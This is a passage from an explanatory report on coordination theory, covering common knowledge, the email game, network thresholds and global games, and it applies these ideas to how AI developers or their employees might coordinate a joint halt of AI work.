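Other field studies fit the idea of complements better. Cantoni and colleagues cite research finding that the spread of an online social network increased protest in Russia, that mobile phones increased it in Africa, and that Chilean students were more likely to protest if their peers did. *Protest without Romance*, a set of research articles, uses a statistical model in which each unit's participation can depend on its neighbours', and finds that participation spills over in the United States. But people who learn that others are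 protesting may also learn when and where to go, or what the protest is about, and neighbours may share the same grievances. The two experiments separate the effect of numbers from these influences more cleanly, though they cover only three cities.

For employees considering a refusal, the two effects can conflict. Having many signers helps protect each of them, but someone who sees 900 names may think another is unnecessary. An organiser who publishes a large number may do better to also publish how many more signers are needed, if that is known.

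### Uncertainty about how many must join

The required number is the number of participants a halt needs to work. It is different from any actor's threshold, although researchers often call both a threshold. Some people can see that the outcome depends on them when they know the required number, but not when they are uncertain about it.

Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, modelled this with groups of eight. Each member starts with the same endowment and can contribute a tenth of it. If at least M members contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. If fewer do, each member loses it with probability r. A contribution changes the outcome only if exactly M − 1 of the others contribute, so it is worth making when

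r × (probability that exactly M − 1 others contribute) > c,

where c is the cost as a share of the endowment, here 0.1.

Suppose the group needs four contributors and everyone knows it. If three have come forward, a fourth is sure to be decisive, and contributing is worthwhile whenever the risk of loss is above 10%. Now suppose, with nothing else changed, that the required number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. A contribution is then decisive with probability 1/9, however many others contribute, and is worthwhile only if the risk is above 90%. Experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), which Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite, support the general point that uncertainty about the required number discourages contributing. Cooperation recovered only when that uncertainty fell to a narrow range.

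Individuals in the 2026 model can pay to learn the required number. Groups were more successful at nearly every level of risk when this cost 1% of the endowment, but less successful when it cost 10%, the same as contributing. The information is never worth more to an individual than the cost of a contribution. When buyers shared the information with their group, cooperation emerged at lower levels of risk, though some members then relied on others to buy it. False reports that no contributions were necessary reduced success, especially when they came from well-connected members, but groups recovered after the sources disappeared.

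These results come from equations and simulations, and the simulated buyers are rather crude. They contribute according to whether the required number is above or below a fixed point, and ignore whether their own contribution is likely to be decisive. The results have some support from an experiment by Xu and Stangenberg (2025), cited by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, in which people could buy exact information about the required number. Groups did better when this was possible, and better still when members could see who had bought it.

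Useful information for a halt would include how quickly a holdout could take over the work that others had stopped. Studying this would probably cost far less than halting. If the findings were public, all the developers could act on them.

### Who is hard to replace

An actor is hard to replace if nobody else can soon take over the work it stops doing. Suppose an actor does a share s of the work, and others take over a fraction q of what it abandons. Its halt reduces the total by s(1 − q). If a company that does 30% of the work halts and competitors take over 90% of what it did, the total falls by 3%, which is less than the 4% reduction when a company that does 5% halts and competitors can take over only 20%.

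The fraction q depends on who else has halted and on how much spare capacity the others have. Suppose three suppliers each deliver 10 units to the same customer. If none can expand, each refusal removes 10 units, so the production function is linear. If each can expand by half, the first refusal removes nothing, because the other two deliver 15 units each, and the second and third refusals remove 15 units each. If each can deliver all 30 units alone, the first two refusals remove nothing and the third removes all 30, as in the weakest-link case.

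Spare capacity can come from outside the industry. During the 1981 air traffic controllers' strike, the US government kept many flights going with supervisors and military controllers. A worker is harder to replace if training takes years, or if other people's work stops without theirs. Scarce skills also give AI researchers some of their bargaining power.

An actor's size alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to a halt. A small supplier that makes a part nobody else can make may be harder to replace than a large one whose competitors have idle factories. An actor can also be hard to replace as a member of the halt. In the accelerating example, A and B can start a halt as a pair, but C cannot take B's place, because A and C together would add only 10 and C's cost is 12.

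Replaceability also changes with time. A customer that loses a supplier may have no alternative this month, but within a year it can redesign its product, find another supplier or train its own staff. A refusal that stops the work at first may later only make the work more expensive.

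## Common knowledge and who can see whom

Developers may all be willing to halt together, and each may know that the others are willing, yet none halts because each doubts that the others know this too. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) gives the example of two colleagues on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them to get off for a drink. Each would like to, but only if the other comes. If one colleague hears the shout but can't tell whether the other did, he stays on the bus. If he sees her look up, he knows that she heard. But she may not know that he heard, in which case she will stay on, and so will he.

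### Levels of knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define common knowledge one level at a time. Let φ be some fact, such as that all seven developers are willing to halt, and write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ". Then E²φ means that everyone knows Eφ, E³φ means that everyone knows E²φ, and common knowledge, Cφ, is the whole series:

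Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ, and so on without end.

Mutual knowledge is only the first term, and the higher terms change what people can work out. In a well-known puzzle, two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Each therefore knows that at least one of them is muddy. But for all Alice knows, her own forehead is clean and Bob sees no mud. Bob is in the same position, so neither knows that the other knows that at least one of them is muddy.

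Their father now announces that at least one child is muddy, and asks whether anyone can prove that they are. Both say no. Alice then reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, realised that he must be the muddy one and said yes. So she must be muddy too. Bob reasons in the same way, and when their father asks again, both say yes. With k muddy children, the muddy ones first say yes when he asks for the kth time.

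The father told the children something they already knew. They still needed his announcement to reach the answer, because without it Bob would have said no whether or not Alice was muddy. Telling each child privately would not have helped. Similarly, if a regulator telephones seven developers one by one and tells each that all seven are willing to halt, each remains unsure what the others have heard. A meeting with all seven in the room removes that doubt.

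### The coordinated attack

A finite number of levels of knowledge is enough for any given number of muddy children, but not for the coordinated attack problem. Two divisions of an army sit on separate hilltops with the enemy in the valley between them. If both attack at once they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured.

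General A sends a message proposing to attack at dawn, and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so he won't attack yet. B realises this and sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement, which also arrives. Now A knows that B has the plan, but B doesn't know that A knows, and B won't attack until he is sure that A will too. So A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but no number of deliveries gives the generals all the levels they need.

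The proof works backwards from the last message. Suppose some plan leads both generals to attack after a certain number of deliveries and guarantees that neither ever attacks alone. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would have attacked even if it hadn't. The other general must then attack in that case too, or the guarantee would fail. So the last message was unnecessary. The same argument applies to every earlier message, so the generals would attack without having communicated at all. But without a message, B has no plan to follow. Therefore no plan with this guarantee ever leads to an attack, even if every message gets through.

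Halpern and Moses proved more generally that, under any plan that guarantees a joint attack, the generals attack only when it is common knowledge between them that they are attacking. They also proved that if any message may fail to arrive, sending messages cannot make a fact common knowledge unless it would have been common knowledge anyway.

Some facts can become common knowledge without any message. If everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Developers could therefore meet once, all together, and agree to halt on a fixed date, and they would need no further messages. But if a developer could withdraw by letter before that date, each of the others would have to wonder whether such a letter had gone out and who had received it.

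Common knowledge would be difficult to achieve even with a perfectly reliable messenger, because everyone has to gain it at the same moment. Halpern and Moses concluded that practical computer networks cannot, strictly speaking, do this. They also described weaker states of knowledge that many such networks can reach, which are enough when everyone only has to act within a set time of one another. Companies rarely need to stop at the same second, so a delay matters less to them than the risk that a message never arrives.

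### The email game

The generals insist on certainty, which few people ever have. But the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1989) showed that a similar problem can remain even when people act on probabilities and almost every message arrives.

Suppose firms A and B are working on something that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is harmless, halting is a waste. If it is dangerous, they face the earlier two-firm assurance game, in which a firm prefers to halt only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will.

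Only A finds out whether the work is dangerous. If it is, A's computer emails B's computer, which automatically sends a confirmation. A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on, until an email is lost. Each email has a 1% chance of being lost, so the computers send about 100 on average before the exchange stops. Each firm sees only how many emails its own computer has sent, and then decides whether to halt.

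Suppose first that B's computer has sent nothing. Either the work is harmless (probability 0.8), or it is dangerous and A's first email was lost (probability 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002). The work is almost certainly harmless, so B continues.

Now suppose that A's computer has sent one email and received no reply. Let e be the chance that an email goes astray. Either A's own email went astray, with probability e, or it arrived and B's confirmation went astray, with probability (1 − e)e. The chance that A's own email was the one that went astray is therefore

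e / (e + (1 − e)e) = 1 / (2 − e),

which is 50.3% when e is 0.01. It is always slightly above half, because B's confirmation can go astray only if A's email has arrived. If A's email didn't arrive, B has sent nothing and continues. So A can be at most 49.7% sure that B will halt. It needs to be 66.7% sure, so A continues too.

Next, suppose that B's computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more. B knows that the work is dangerous. Either its confirmation was lost, in which case A has sent only one email and continues, or A's second email was lost. The odds are the same as before, so B continues. The same reasoning applies however many emails a firm has sent, so neither firm ever halts, although both would gain by halting together.

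*Faulty Communication*, a later article on variations of the game, shows that this conclusion also holds when more than two players hold public meetings but never all meet at once. Overlapping meetings among developers may therefore be a poor substitute for a single meeting that they all attend.

### Being almost sure

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet (1989) proposed common p-belief as a substitute for common knowledge when people act on probabilities. A person p-believes a fact if they give it a probability of at least p. The fact is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on. If p is high enough to outweigh the risk of acting alone, people can coordinate almost as if they had common knowledge.

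After a hundred emails in the email game, both firms are certain of the danger, and certain through many levels that the other knows of it. But the firm waiting for a reply still thinks its last email was more likely lost than not. The danger is common p-belief only for p up to 49.7%, which is too low for firms that need to be two-thirds sure.

Removing the confirmations solves the problem. Suppose A sends one email and neither firm expects a reply. A halts if the work is dangerous, and B halts if it receives the email. A is 99% sure that B will halt, and getting no reply doesn't make A less sure, because it didn't expect one. If B receives the email, it is certain that A will halt.

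*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that a mediator who writes to both firms can also produce coordination, if few enough messages fail. The table gives the greatest confidence a firm can have in the others at the weakest point of each arrangement.

| How the firms communicate | 1% of emails go astray | 10% go astray | 40% go astray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless automatic confirmations | 49.7% | 47.4% | 37.5% |
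| One email from A to B, no confirmation | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| Mediator emails both firms | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| Mediator emails seven firms, each of which needs all the others | 94% | 53% | 5% |

If a mediator emails each firm separately and each email has a 10% chance of not arriving, the mediator can get two firms to halt together but not seven, because each of the seven must count on six other emails having arrived. Separate emails may therefore be too unreliable to coordinate an entire industry.

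The other remedy is to raise the payoff for halting alone. If that payoff were 1.5 instead of 0, a firm would need to be only one-third sure that its rival would halt. A firm waiting for a reply is 49.7% sure that its email arrived, so the two firms could halt together even with endless confirmations. In each of these cases, though, a joint halt is possible but not guaranteed, because both firms could still continue if each expected the other to.

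Real people may also coordinate better than the theory predicts, because they don't follow the chain of reasoning to its end. The economist Strzalecki calls the email game one of the quintessential illustrations of this. Most people who had exchanged a dozen confirmations would probably go ahead.

### The square and the kite

With more than two people, the outcome also depends on who talks to whom. *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe, 1999) models people who tell their neighbours in a network how many participants they need before they will join. Each person knows their neighbours' thresholds and which of those neighbours talk to each other. They join only if they are certain that enough others will, and if several outcomes are possible, the one with the most participants occurs.

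Suppose Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev will each take part only if at least three people do, themselves included. In the square, Ann and Cara each talk to Ben and Dev, but Ann and Cara don't talk to each other, and neither do Ben and Dev.

Ann knows that three people are willing: herself, Ben and Dev. But she doesn't know whether Cara is. If Cara were unwilling, Ben would know of only two willing people, himself and Ann, and would stay at home. Dev would be in the same position. So Ann can't rely on either of them, and stays at home. The other three reason the same way. Nobody acts, although all four are willing and each knows of enough willing people.

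In the kite, Ann, Ben and Cara all talk to one another, and Dev talks only to Ann. The kite has four links, like the square, but now Ann, Ben and Cara each know that all three of them are willing and that the other two know it, so all three act. Dev stays at home because he knows only about himself and Ann.

A group can fail to act even when one member knows that everyone is willing. Suppose three people will each take part only if at least one other does. Two of them tell the third that they are willing, but hear nothing from anyone. The third now knows that all three are willing, but the first two have no assurance that anyone will join them, so they stay at home. The third can work this out and stays at home too. An organiser who has collected private promises from every company is in a similar position until the companies learn what the others have promised.

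Chwe assumes that people report their willingness truthfully, which rival firms may not do. In the assurance game above, a firm that continues gets 3 if its rival halts and 2 if it doesn't. The firm gains from its rival's halt whether or not it halts itself, so it has a reason to promise to halt even if it doesn't intend to. *All-purpose minimal sufficient networks in the threshold game* (De Jaegher 2009) attributes this objection to the game theorist Robert Aumann, but adds that in experiments by Cooper and colleagues (1992), players who could talk beforehand did reach the better equilibrium. Talk among companies is probably more useful when each can check what the others do afterwards.

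### Cliques and the fragility of cascades

A clique is a set of people who all talk to one another, like the triangle in the kite. In *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks*, Chwe (2000) showed that the smallest networks that get everyone to take part can sort people into stages, from initial adopters through followers to late adopters. The network helps by letting people in each stage learn about the earlier stages and by creating common knowledge within each stage.

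Common knowledge within a stage explains why Chwe thought cascade models exaggerate how easily a halt can stall. In the earlier gapped list of developers, with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the halt stalled after one developer. If the two with thresholds of 2 talk to each other, and both know that the first has halted, each can count on two others, the first developer and the one it is talking to. They halt together, and the remaining four follow in turn.

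The outcome also changes in the earlier example, where two committed developers attract nobody and the thresholds are 0, 0, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the two developers with thresholds of 3 talk, each can count on three others, and the halt reaches all seven. A wider gap in the thresholds requires a larger clique. With thresholds of 0, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6, all three developers with thresholds of 3 have to talk, because two aren't enough.

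So in a small industry, a conversation between the right two companies may do as much as lowering one company's threshold. Chwe's result doesn't mean that cascades are robust in general, because the people in the gap have to be in touch with one another and somebody has to know who they are. Chwe (1996) also found that spreading out the people most willing to act can help a group, but spreading them too thinly can harm it.

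It would be difficult to design a network for each set of thresholds when nobody is sure what they are. De Jaegher looked for one that works whatever the thresholds, as long as everyone would join if all the others did. In this network, the members of a core group all talk to one another. The core has as many members as the most cautious person needs to have taking part, counting that person. Everyone outside the core hears from all its members and need not talk to anyone. If the most cautious of seven developers needs three others to join, any four of the seven can form the core. The four send 12 one-way messages among themselves and 12 more to the three outside, for a total of 24, compared with 42 if all seven talked to one another.

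De Jaegher compares the core to a committee whose agreement is enough to persuade everyone else. But this arrangement makes the less cautious developers behave more cautiously. A developer outside the core may be willing to halt if just one other does, but if each of the four core members is waiting for the other three, the outside developer cannot rely on any of them until it knows that all four are available. If one of the four drops out, the halt may collapse. A larger core would be safer, but more developers would have to agree.

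### Close friends and acquaintances

Sociologists distinguish strong ties, between close friends, from weak ties, between acquaintances. Close friends tend to know one another, so news passed along strong ties keeps reaching people who have already heard it. Chwe drew two 30-person networks, one with strong ties and one with weak ties, in which each person hears from three others. After four steps, a given person has received news from nearly everyone in the weak-tie network, but from only about a third of the group in the strong-tie network.

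The sociologist Doug McAdam studied volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer, a civil rights campaign in Mississippi, and found that people with a strong tie to another potential participant were more likely to take part. Weak ties made no difference, though one might expect them to be better for organising. The usual explanation is that close friends have more influence. Chwe suggested another reason, that the friends of two people with a strong tie probably know one another, so each can know what the others know, as in the triangle of the kite.

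McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen later found that the effect of strong ties disappeared once they took account of membership in organisations, such as churches and civil rights groups. Chwe took both strong ties and membership as signs of belonging to a group whose members' willingness to take part is common knowledge among them. But these organisations may also encourage members to act for other reasons, such as a shared identity, and the Freedom Summer data cannot separate these explanations. Chwe proposed asking participants whether their participating friends knew one another.

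In his 1999 model, strong ties are better for collective action when thresholds are low, and weak ties are better when thresholds are high. People hear first from their friends, then from friends of friends, then from people further away. If everyone needs the same number of participants, a person acts once they know of a group of that size whose members have all had time to hear from one another. In a close-knit network, the members of a group of three or four hear from one another almost at once. But a group of 15 usually extends beyond any circle of friends, and its members learn about one another sooner through weak ties.

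Two or three researchers who want to refuse a task together can thus rely on their friendship. A refusal by several hundred employees also needs connections between teams and offices, or some way to reach everybody at once.

### Why publicity works

A public event can create common knowledge all at once, while a network does so through many separate conversations. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe argued that this is part of the purpose of ceremonies and rallies. A person at a coronation or a demonstration sees both the event and the rest of the crowd watching it. When people face one another in a circle, each can check that the others are paying attention. If a group dances together, anyone who isn't paying attention soon disrupts the pattern. When a speaker repeats a phrase, listeners know that others are more likely to have heard it. Chwe also noted that censors typically crack down hardest on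 public communication.

The same reasoning applies to a published list of names. Employees who sign a letter circulating in private chats may each know of a few other signers, but when the letter appears in a newspaper, every reader knows that many others have seen it. Publication can also discourage people, because a short list makes it common knowledge that few have signed.

Chwe looked for evidence in the price of American television advertising. With some products, such as beer, people care more about what others buy. Chwe called these products social goods and reasoned that their makers should pay extra to advertise on popular programmes, whose viewers know that many others are watching. In data on 119 brands, advertisers of social goods paid $1.17 (about 20%) more per thousand households than other advertisers, after allowing for the audience's age, sex, income and other characteristics.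 Chwe acknowledged that his social goods were mostly products aimed at men, especially beer, so he may have measured what brewers will pay to reach beer drinkers.

A field study by the political scientist Eric Arias gives more direct evidence because it varied how publicly people heard the same content. Chwe describes it in an article for CASBS, a research centre at Stanford University. Villagers who heard a radio soap opera on a CD player at home did not significantly change their attitudes to violence against women. Attitudes did change among villagers who heard it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting. This may also be because people discussed it more after hearing it together. And people risk much less by changing an attitude than by joining a strike or halting a company's main line of work.

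### What people use instead of infinite reasoning

Nobody can hold an endless series of thoughts about other people's thoughts. According to *Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015), reasoning even a few levels deep rarely affects what people do, including when two passenger jets may be about to collide. Common knowledge could still matter if people recognise it in some simpler way.

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, tested this in four experiments, with 1,033 participants in all according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In one scenario, participants were bakers deciding whether to make hot dog buns, which were a good choice only if a butcher made hot dogs. The butcher did so only when the price was high enough. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*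 describes four versions:

- A messenger told the baker the price, but not the butcher.
- The messenger told both, but the butcher didn't know that the baker knew.
- The butcher also knew that the baker would hear the price, but not that the baker knew the butcher had heard it.
- A loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

Only about 10% of participants chose to make buns in the first version, compared with just under half in the second and third. More people made that choice with the loudspeaker than in any version with the messenger. Thomas and colleagues concluded that people treat common knowledge as a separate category, not just as one more level of knowledge. Yet nearly half were willing to take the risk without it. Finite levels of knowledge may therefore be enough for some people to start a halt, if only a few are needed and they would lose little by being wrong. The bakers risked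 far less than a company would by halting alone.

These experiments show that public information makes people more willing to coordinate, but not why. An announcement might prompt people to act without thinking about what others know. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) asked about such thoughts more directly in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*. In their first study, 60 people read short stories and rated how certain they were that a character held various beliefs. In one story, two neighbours watering a garden both saw a car crash in front of them. In other versions, one neighbour was indoors and heard about the crash from a roommate.

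When the neighbours had seen the crash together, participants were on average 88% certain that the character believed it had happened, and 76% certain that he believed his neighbour knew he was aware of it. With four more layers of "she knows that I know", their certainty fell only to 73%. The researchers then asked whether the character would be justified in holding an 18-layer belief, which nobody could follow. About 63% of participants said yes when the neighbours had seen the crash together, and 23% when only one of them knew what the other knew. In a second study, with 57 people and animated videos, the figures were 90% for a public event and 18% when neither witness knew about the other.

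De Freitas and colleagues concluded that people combine a limited ability to reason about others' thoughts with a sense that an event is "out there" for all to see. In effect, when people see that an event is public, they assume as many further levels as they need. The samples were small, and the participants had nothing at stake because they were judging fictional characters. But the results fit the earlier finding that loudspeakers work better than messengers.

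People rely on other shortcuts too. Halpern and Moses mention community membership, which lets every licensed driver assume that the others know what a red light means. Shaking hands makes an agreement common knowledge between two people. In Next Big Idea Club's *From Game Theory to Gossip*, the psychologist Steven Pinker adds conventions and conspicuous meeting places, such as the clock at Grand Central Station in New York. Members of a group that has halted together before can expect one another to remember that precedent.

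These shortcuts can also mislead. In the 2026 experiments, participants were often fairly confident that characters held beliefs about each other's knowledge that the characters had no grounds for. When neither witness in the videos could see the other, participants rated such beliefs at 30% to 36%, although the correct rating was close to zero. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the study, and the third caught it.

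A company could make this mistake about its rivals. Its executives may have often told each other that they would halt if others did, and so come to assume that everyone in the industry knows it. They may then take their rivals' silence as a refusal, even though the rivals have never heard the offer.

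## Joining under private doubt

In the email game, the firms were unsure only whether their messages had arrived. Companies considering a halt are usually also unsure how hard it will be to make it work, and each has its own estimate. Economists study such cases with global games, in which each player receives a slightly inaccurate private signal of what is at stake. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that even a tiny inaccuracy can leave a single equilibrium where there would otherwise be two.

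With two players, each ends up choosing the action that pays best on average if the other is equally likely to halt or continue. In the earlier assurance game between two firms, halting then pays 2 on average and continuing pays 2.5, so both firms continue, although each would get 4 if both halted. If the payoff for halting alone rose from 0 to anything above 1, both would halt.

### The regime-change game

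Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used this approach in 1998 to explain speculative attacks on currencies. Economists call the version for large groups the regime-change game because they also apply it to revolutions. The form here follows *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007).

Each of many small actors decides whether to join an action. The action succeeds if the share who join is at least d, the difficulty. Joining costs c, which lies between 0 and 1, and success pays 1 to each actor who joined. A joiner gets 1 − c if the action succeeds and −c if it fails, while staying out pays 0. So an actor joins if the chance of success is greater than c.

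Suppose everyone knows d. When d is 0 or less, the action succeeds even if nobody joins, and when d is above 1, it fails even if everyone joins. In between, there are two equilibria, one in which everyone joins and one in which nobody does.

Now suppose that each actor sees only a private signal x, which is d plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Before seeing it, the actor regards all difficulties as equally likely. Suppose everyone joins if their signal is at or below some cutoff x\*. Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

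At difficulty d, the share who join is the share whose signals fall below the cutoff, Φ((x\* − d)/σ). This share falls as d rises. The action just succeeds at a critical difficulty d\*, where the share who join equals the share needed:

Φ((x\* − d\*)/σ) = d\*.

An actor whose signal is exactly x\* must be indifferent between joining and staying out, so for this actor the chance that d is at or below d\* must equal c:

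Φ((d\* − x\*)/σ) = c.

Because the normal curve is symmetric, the left-hand sides of these two equations add up to 1. So d\* + c = 1, and

d\* = 1 − c.

As σ shrinks, the cutoff x\* also approaches 1 − c. If actors start with a different view of which difficulties are likely, d\* is not exactly 1 − c but approaches it as their signals become precise.

A simpler argument gives the same result. An actor at the cutoff cannot tell whether their signal is high or low compared with other people's, so the share of others who join is equally likely to be anything from none to all. The chance that this share is at least d is 1 − d, and joining is worthwhile if 1 − d is greater than c. Morris and Shin (2000) point out in *Global Games* that an actor who assumed these equal odds from the start would make the same choice as one who had worked through everybody's beliefs about everybody else's.

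### Why the other equilibria disappear

The equilibrium found in the derivation is the only one, and an example with c = 0.3 and σ = 0.1 shows why. An actor with a signal of 0.05 or less sees at least a 30% chance that d is 0 or below, in which case the action succeeds even if nobody joins. Such an actor therefore joins whatever the others do. If all such actors join, the action succeeds at any difficulty up to 0.15. Joining is then worthwhile for anyone with a signal up to 0.21, and if they all join, the action succeeds up to a difficulty of 0.27. Repeating the reasoning raises this limit to 0.36, and so on.

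The same reasoning applies to high signals. Actors with signals above 1.05 stay out whatever the others do, so the action cannot succeed at a difficulty above 0.92. This discourages actors with slightly lower signals, which brings the limit down to 0.86, then 0.82. The two sequences meet at 0.7, which is 1 − c. If everyone knew that d was 0.5, neither sequence could start, and both equilibria would remain.

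### What the cost of joining changes

A halt can need up to 70% of the group and still succeed when c = 0.3, but only up to 40% when c = 0.6. A halt that needs half the group therefore succeeds at c = 0.3 and fails at c = 0.6, even though everyone would still gain 0.4 if all joined. It fails because an actor who joins when too few others do loses 0.6, and nobody can be sure enough of avoiding that loss.

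Near the critical difficulty, a small change in difficulty has a large effect on how many people join. If c is 0.6 and the private errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, about 99% of the group joins at a difficulty of 0.35, but fewer than 1% join at 0.45. An observer might mistake this drop for a collapse of support, even though the halt has only become slightly harder.

Organisers can also reduce the loss from a failed attempt without changing the rewards of success. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) models coups in which a participant gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails. Joining is worthwhile when the chance of success is above k/(b + k). This threshold replaces c, so the critical difficulty becomes b/(b + k). If b and k are equal, a halt can succeed when it needs no more than half the group. A fund that covered half of each member's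 loss after a failure would raise this limit to two-thirds.

In this model, only those who join receive the reward, so it has to be something like the goodwill of customers. As in the earlier example of ten firms, the safety that everyone shares gives no firm a reason to join.

### Adding a public estimate

Suppose an institute now publishes an estimate of the difficulty, and all the actors know that the others have seen it. Let α be the precision of the public estimate and β the precision of the private signals, where precision is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation. Angeletos and colleagues, who treat the public estimate as a belief that all actors share at the start, give the condition for a single equilibrium whatever the estimate turns out to be:

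β ≥ α²/(2π).

The standard deviation of the private errors must be no more than about 2.5 times the square of the standard deviation of the public errors. If the public standard deviation is 0.2, the private one can be as high as 0.10, but halving the public one to 0.1 lowers that limit to 0.025.

The table gives the critical difficulty when joining costs 0.6 and the private errors have a standard deviation of 0.05.

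| Public estimate of the difficulty | Its standard deviation | Halt succeeds up to a difficulty of |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01, 0.41 or above 0.99, depending on the equilibrium |

The public estimate has only about 6% of the weight in each actor's own view of the difficulty when its standard deviation is 0.2. Lowering the estimate from 0.5 to 0.3 changes that view by about 0.01 but raises the critical difficulty from 0.31 to 0.49, mostly because of what actors expect of each other. A discouraging estimate makes each actor think the others have probably received slightly worse private signals and so are less likely to join. Morris and Shin show that this effect can persist even when private signals are so precise that people almost ignore the public estimate in forming their own. They suggest that financial markets may seem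 to overreact to central bank announcements for this reason.

In the last row, the public estimate is precise. An actor whose private signal looks better than the public estimate suspects that the signal is too favorable by chance, and expects other people's signals to be closer to the public estimate. The actor therefore no longer considers every share of joiners equally likely. Almost any feasible halt succeeds if everyone expects the others to join, and almost none does if everyone expects them to stay out.

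Publicity can therefore help or hurt a halt. With private signals alone and a cost of 0.6, a halt that needs half the group fails, while one that needs 30% succeeds. Adding a precise public estimate makes it possible for the first to succeed and for the second to fail. A widely reported accident, such as one at an AI company, can also act as a public signal. It may show how much a halt is needed, but also how far the holdouts would go to keep working.

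A failed attempt is also a public signal. If joining costs 0.6 and the private errors are very small, everyone learns from the failure that the difficulty was above 0.4. Nobody can then believe that the halt would succeed without any participants, so the chain of reasoning that began with the most optimistic actors can no longer start. Angeletos and colleagues show that there is then always an equilibrium in which nobody tries again, although new private information can make another attempt possible. A second attempt by the same companies against the same difficulty therefore has worse prospects, whereas in Granovetter's model one failed riot was little guide to the next, because a new crowd would have different thresholds.

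### An experiment with 345 students

In *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels compared private and public information in the laboratory. Their working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona with 15 students in each. In every round, the students each made ten choices between a sure payment of 20 or 50 points and a risky option. The risky option paid Y points if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. The computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90.

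A higher Y meant both a larger reward and an easier task. In most sessions, the risky option succeeded only if at least ten of the 15 students chose it when Y was 40, but five were enough when Y was 60. Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each student saw a private number within 10 of Y.

Most students behaved roughly as the theory assumes. About 92% of their strategies were consistent with taking the risk only above a single switching point. The table compares the predicted switching points with the average value of Y above which the risky option succeeded. It covers students new to the experiment in sessions with the requirements just described.

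| | Sure payment of 20 | Sure payment of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best equilibrium for the group if all see Y | 20 | 50 |
| Global-game prediction, private numbers | 41.8 | 66.0 |
| Observed, private numbers | 44.2 | 54.7 |
| Global-game prediction as the noise vanishes | 44.0 | 64.0 |
| Observed, everyone sees Y | 40.5 | 52.8 |

The theory predicted the students' choices well when the sure payment was 20. When it was 50, the students took the risk at much lower values of Y than predicted. Raising the sure payment, which a student gives up by joining, made them more cautious, but only about half as much as the theory predicts. This supports the claim that people join more readily when they give up less by joining, but gives less reason to trust the exact formula.

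The results departed most clearly from theory when everyone could see Y. Theory allows several equilibria in that case, so the outcome should be hard to predict, but the results varied from session to session about as much as they did with private numbers. Within sessions, the students coordinated better with public information. One value of Y cleanly separated failures from successes in 24 of 26 cases, compared with 9 of 24 with private numbers. The value of Y needed for success was also 2.45 points lower on average, after allowing for other differences between sessions, so public information made joint action slightly more common.

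Heinemann and colleagues found that the choices under public information fitted a simpler rule, in which each student expects every other student to take the risk with a probability of about two-thirds. They arrived at this figure after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test. In a follow-up experiment, they found that most people overestimate the chance of success when many must join and underestimate it when few must. Baker and colleagues cite two later studies that also count against the theory. In one, there was only limited support for its predictions, and in the other, models in which people reason only a few steps ahead often fitted behaviour better.

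No group in the 2001 working paper settled on an equilibrium that needed more than 12 of its 15 members. A halt that needs every company therefore requires a larger share of participants than any equilibrium these students settled on.

### A few large actors

The model uses a large group to simplify the mathematics, but its simple rule also works for small groups of equal actors. Suppose a halt needs K of seven developers. If a developer thinks the number of others who will join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6, it puts the chance that enough will join, counting itself, at (8 − K)/7. If joining costs 0.3 of the reward, the developer joins when K is five or less, and if it costs 0.6, when K is three or less. If the halt needs all seven, the cost must be below one-seventh of the reward.

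Real developers differ in size and in what they know. In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove that a single outcome survives as the noise vanishes, even with any number of unequal players, but which outcome survives may depend on the exact form of the noise. Morris and Shin describe a currency model with one large trader and many small ones, where the outcome depends on how well informed the large trader is compared with the others. So an outsider who knew every developer's costs might still be unable to predict the result.

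A few large companies can also watch one another, whereas the actors in the basic model choose at the same time. In *Observing Actions in Global Games* (2021), each actor receives a private signal of how far the number joining exceeds the number needed. Several equilibria return once the standard deviation of the signal's error is below about 0.4, or 40% of the group. Companies that follow each other's hiring and product launches might easily be that well informed. Open disagreement can have the opposite effect. In *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013), there is a single equilibrium if the players publicly disagree enough about the payoffs.

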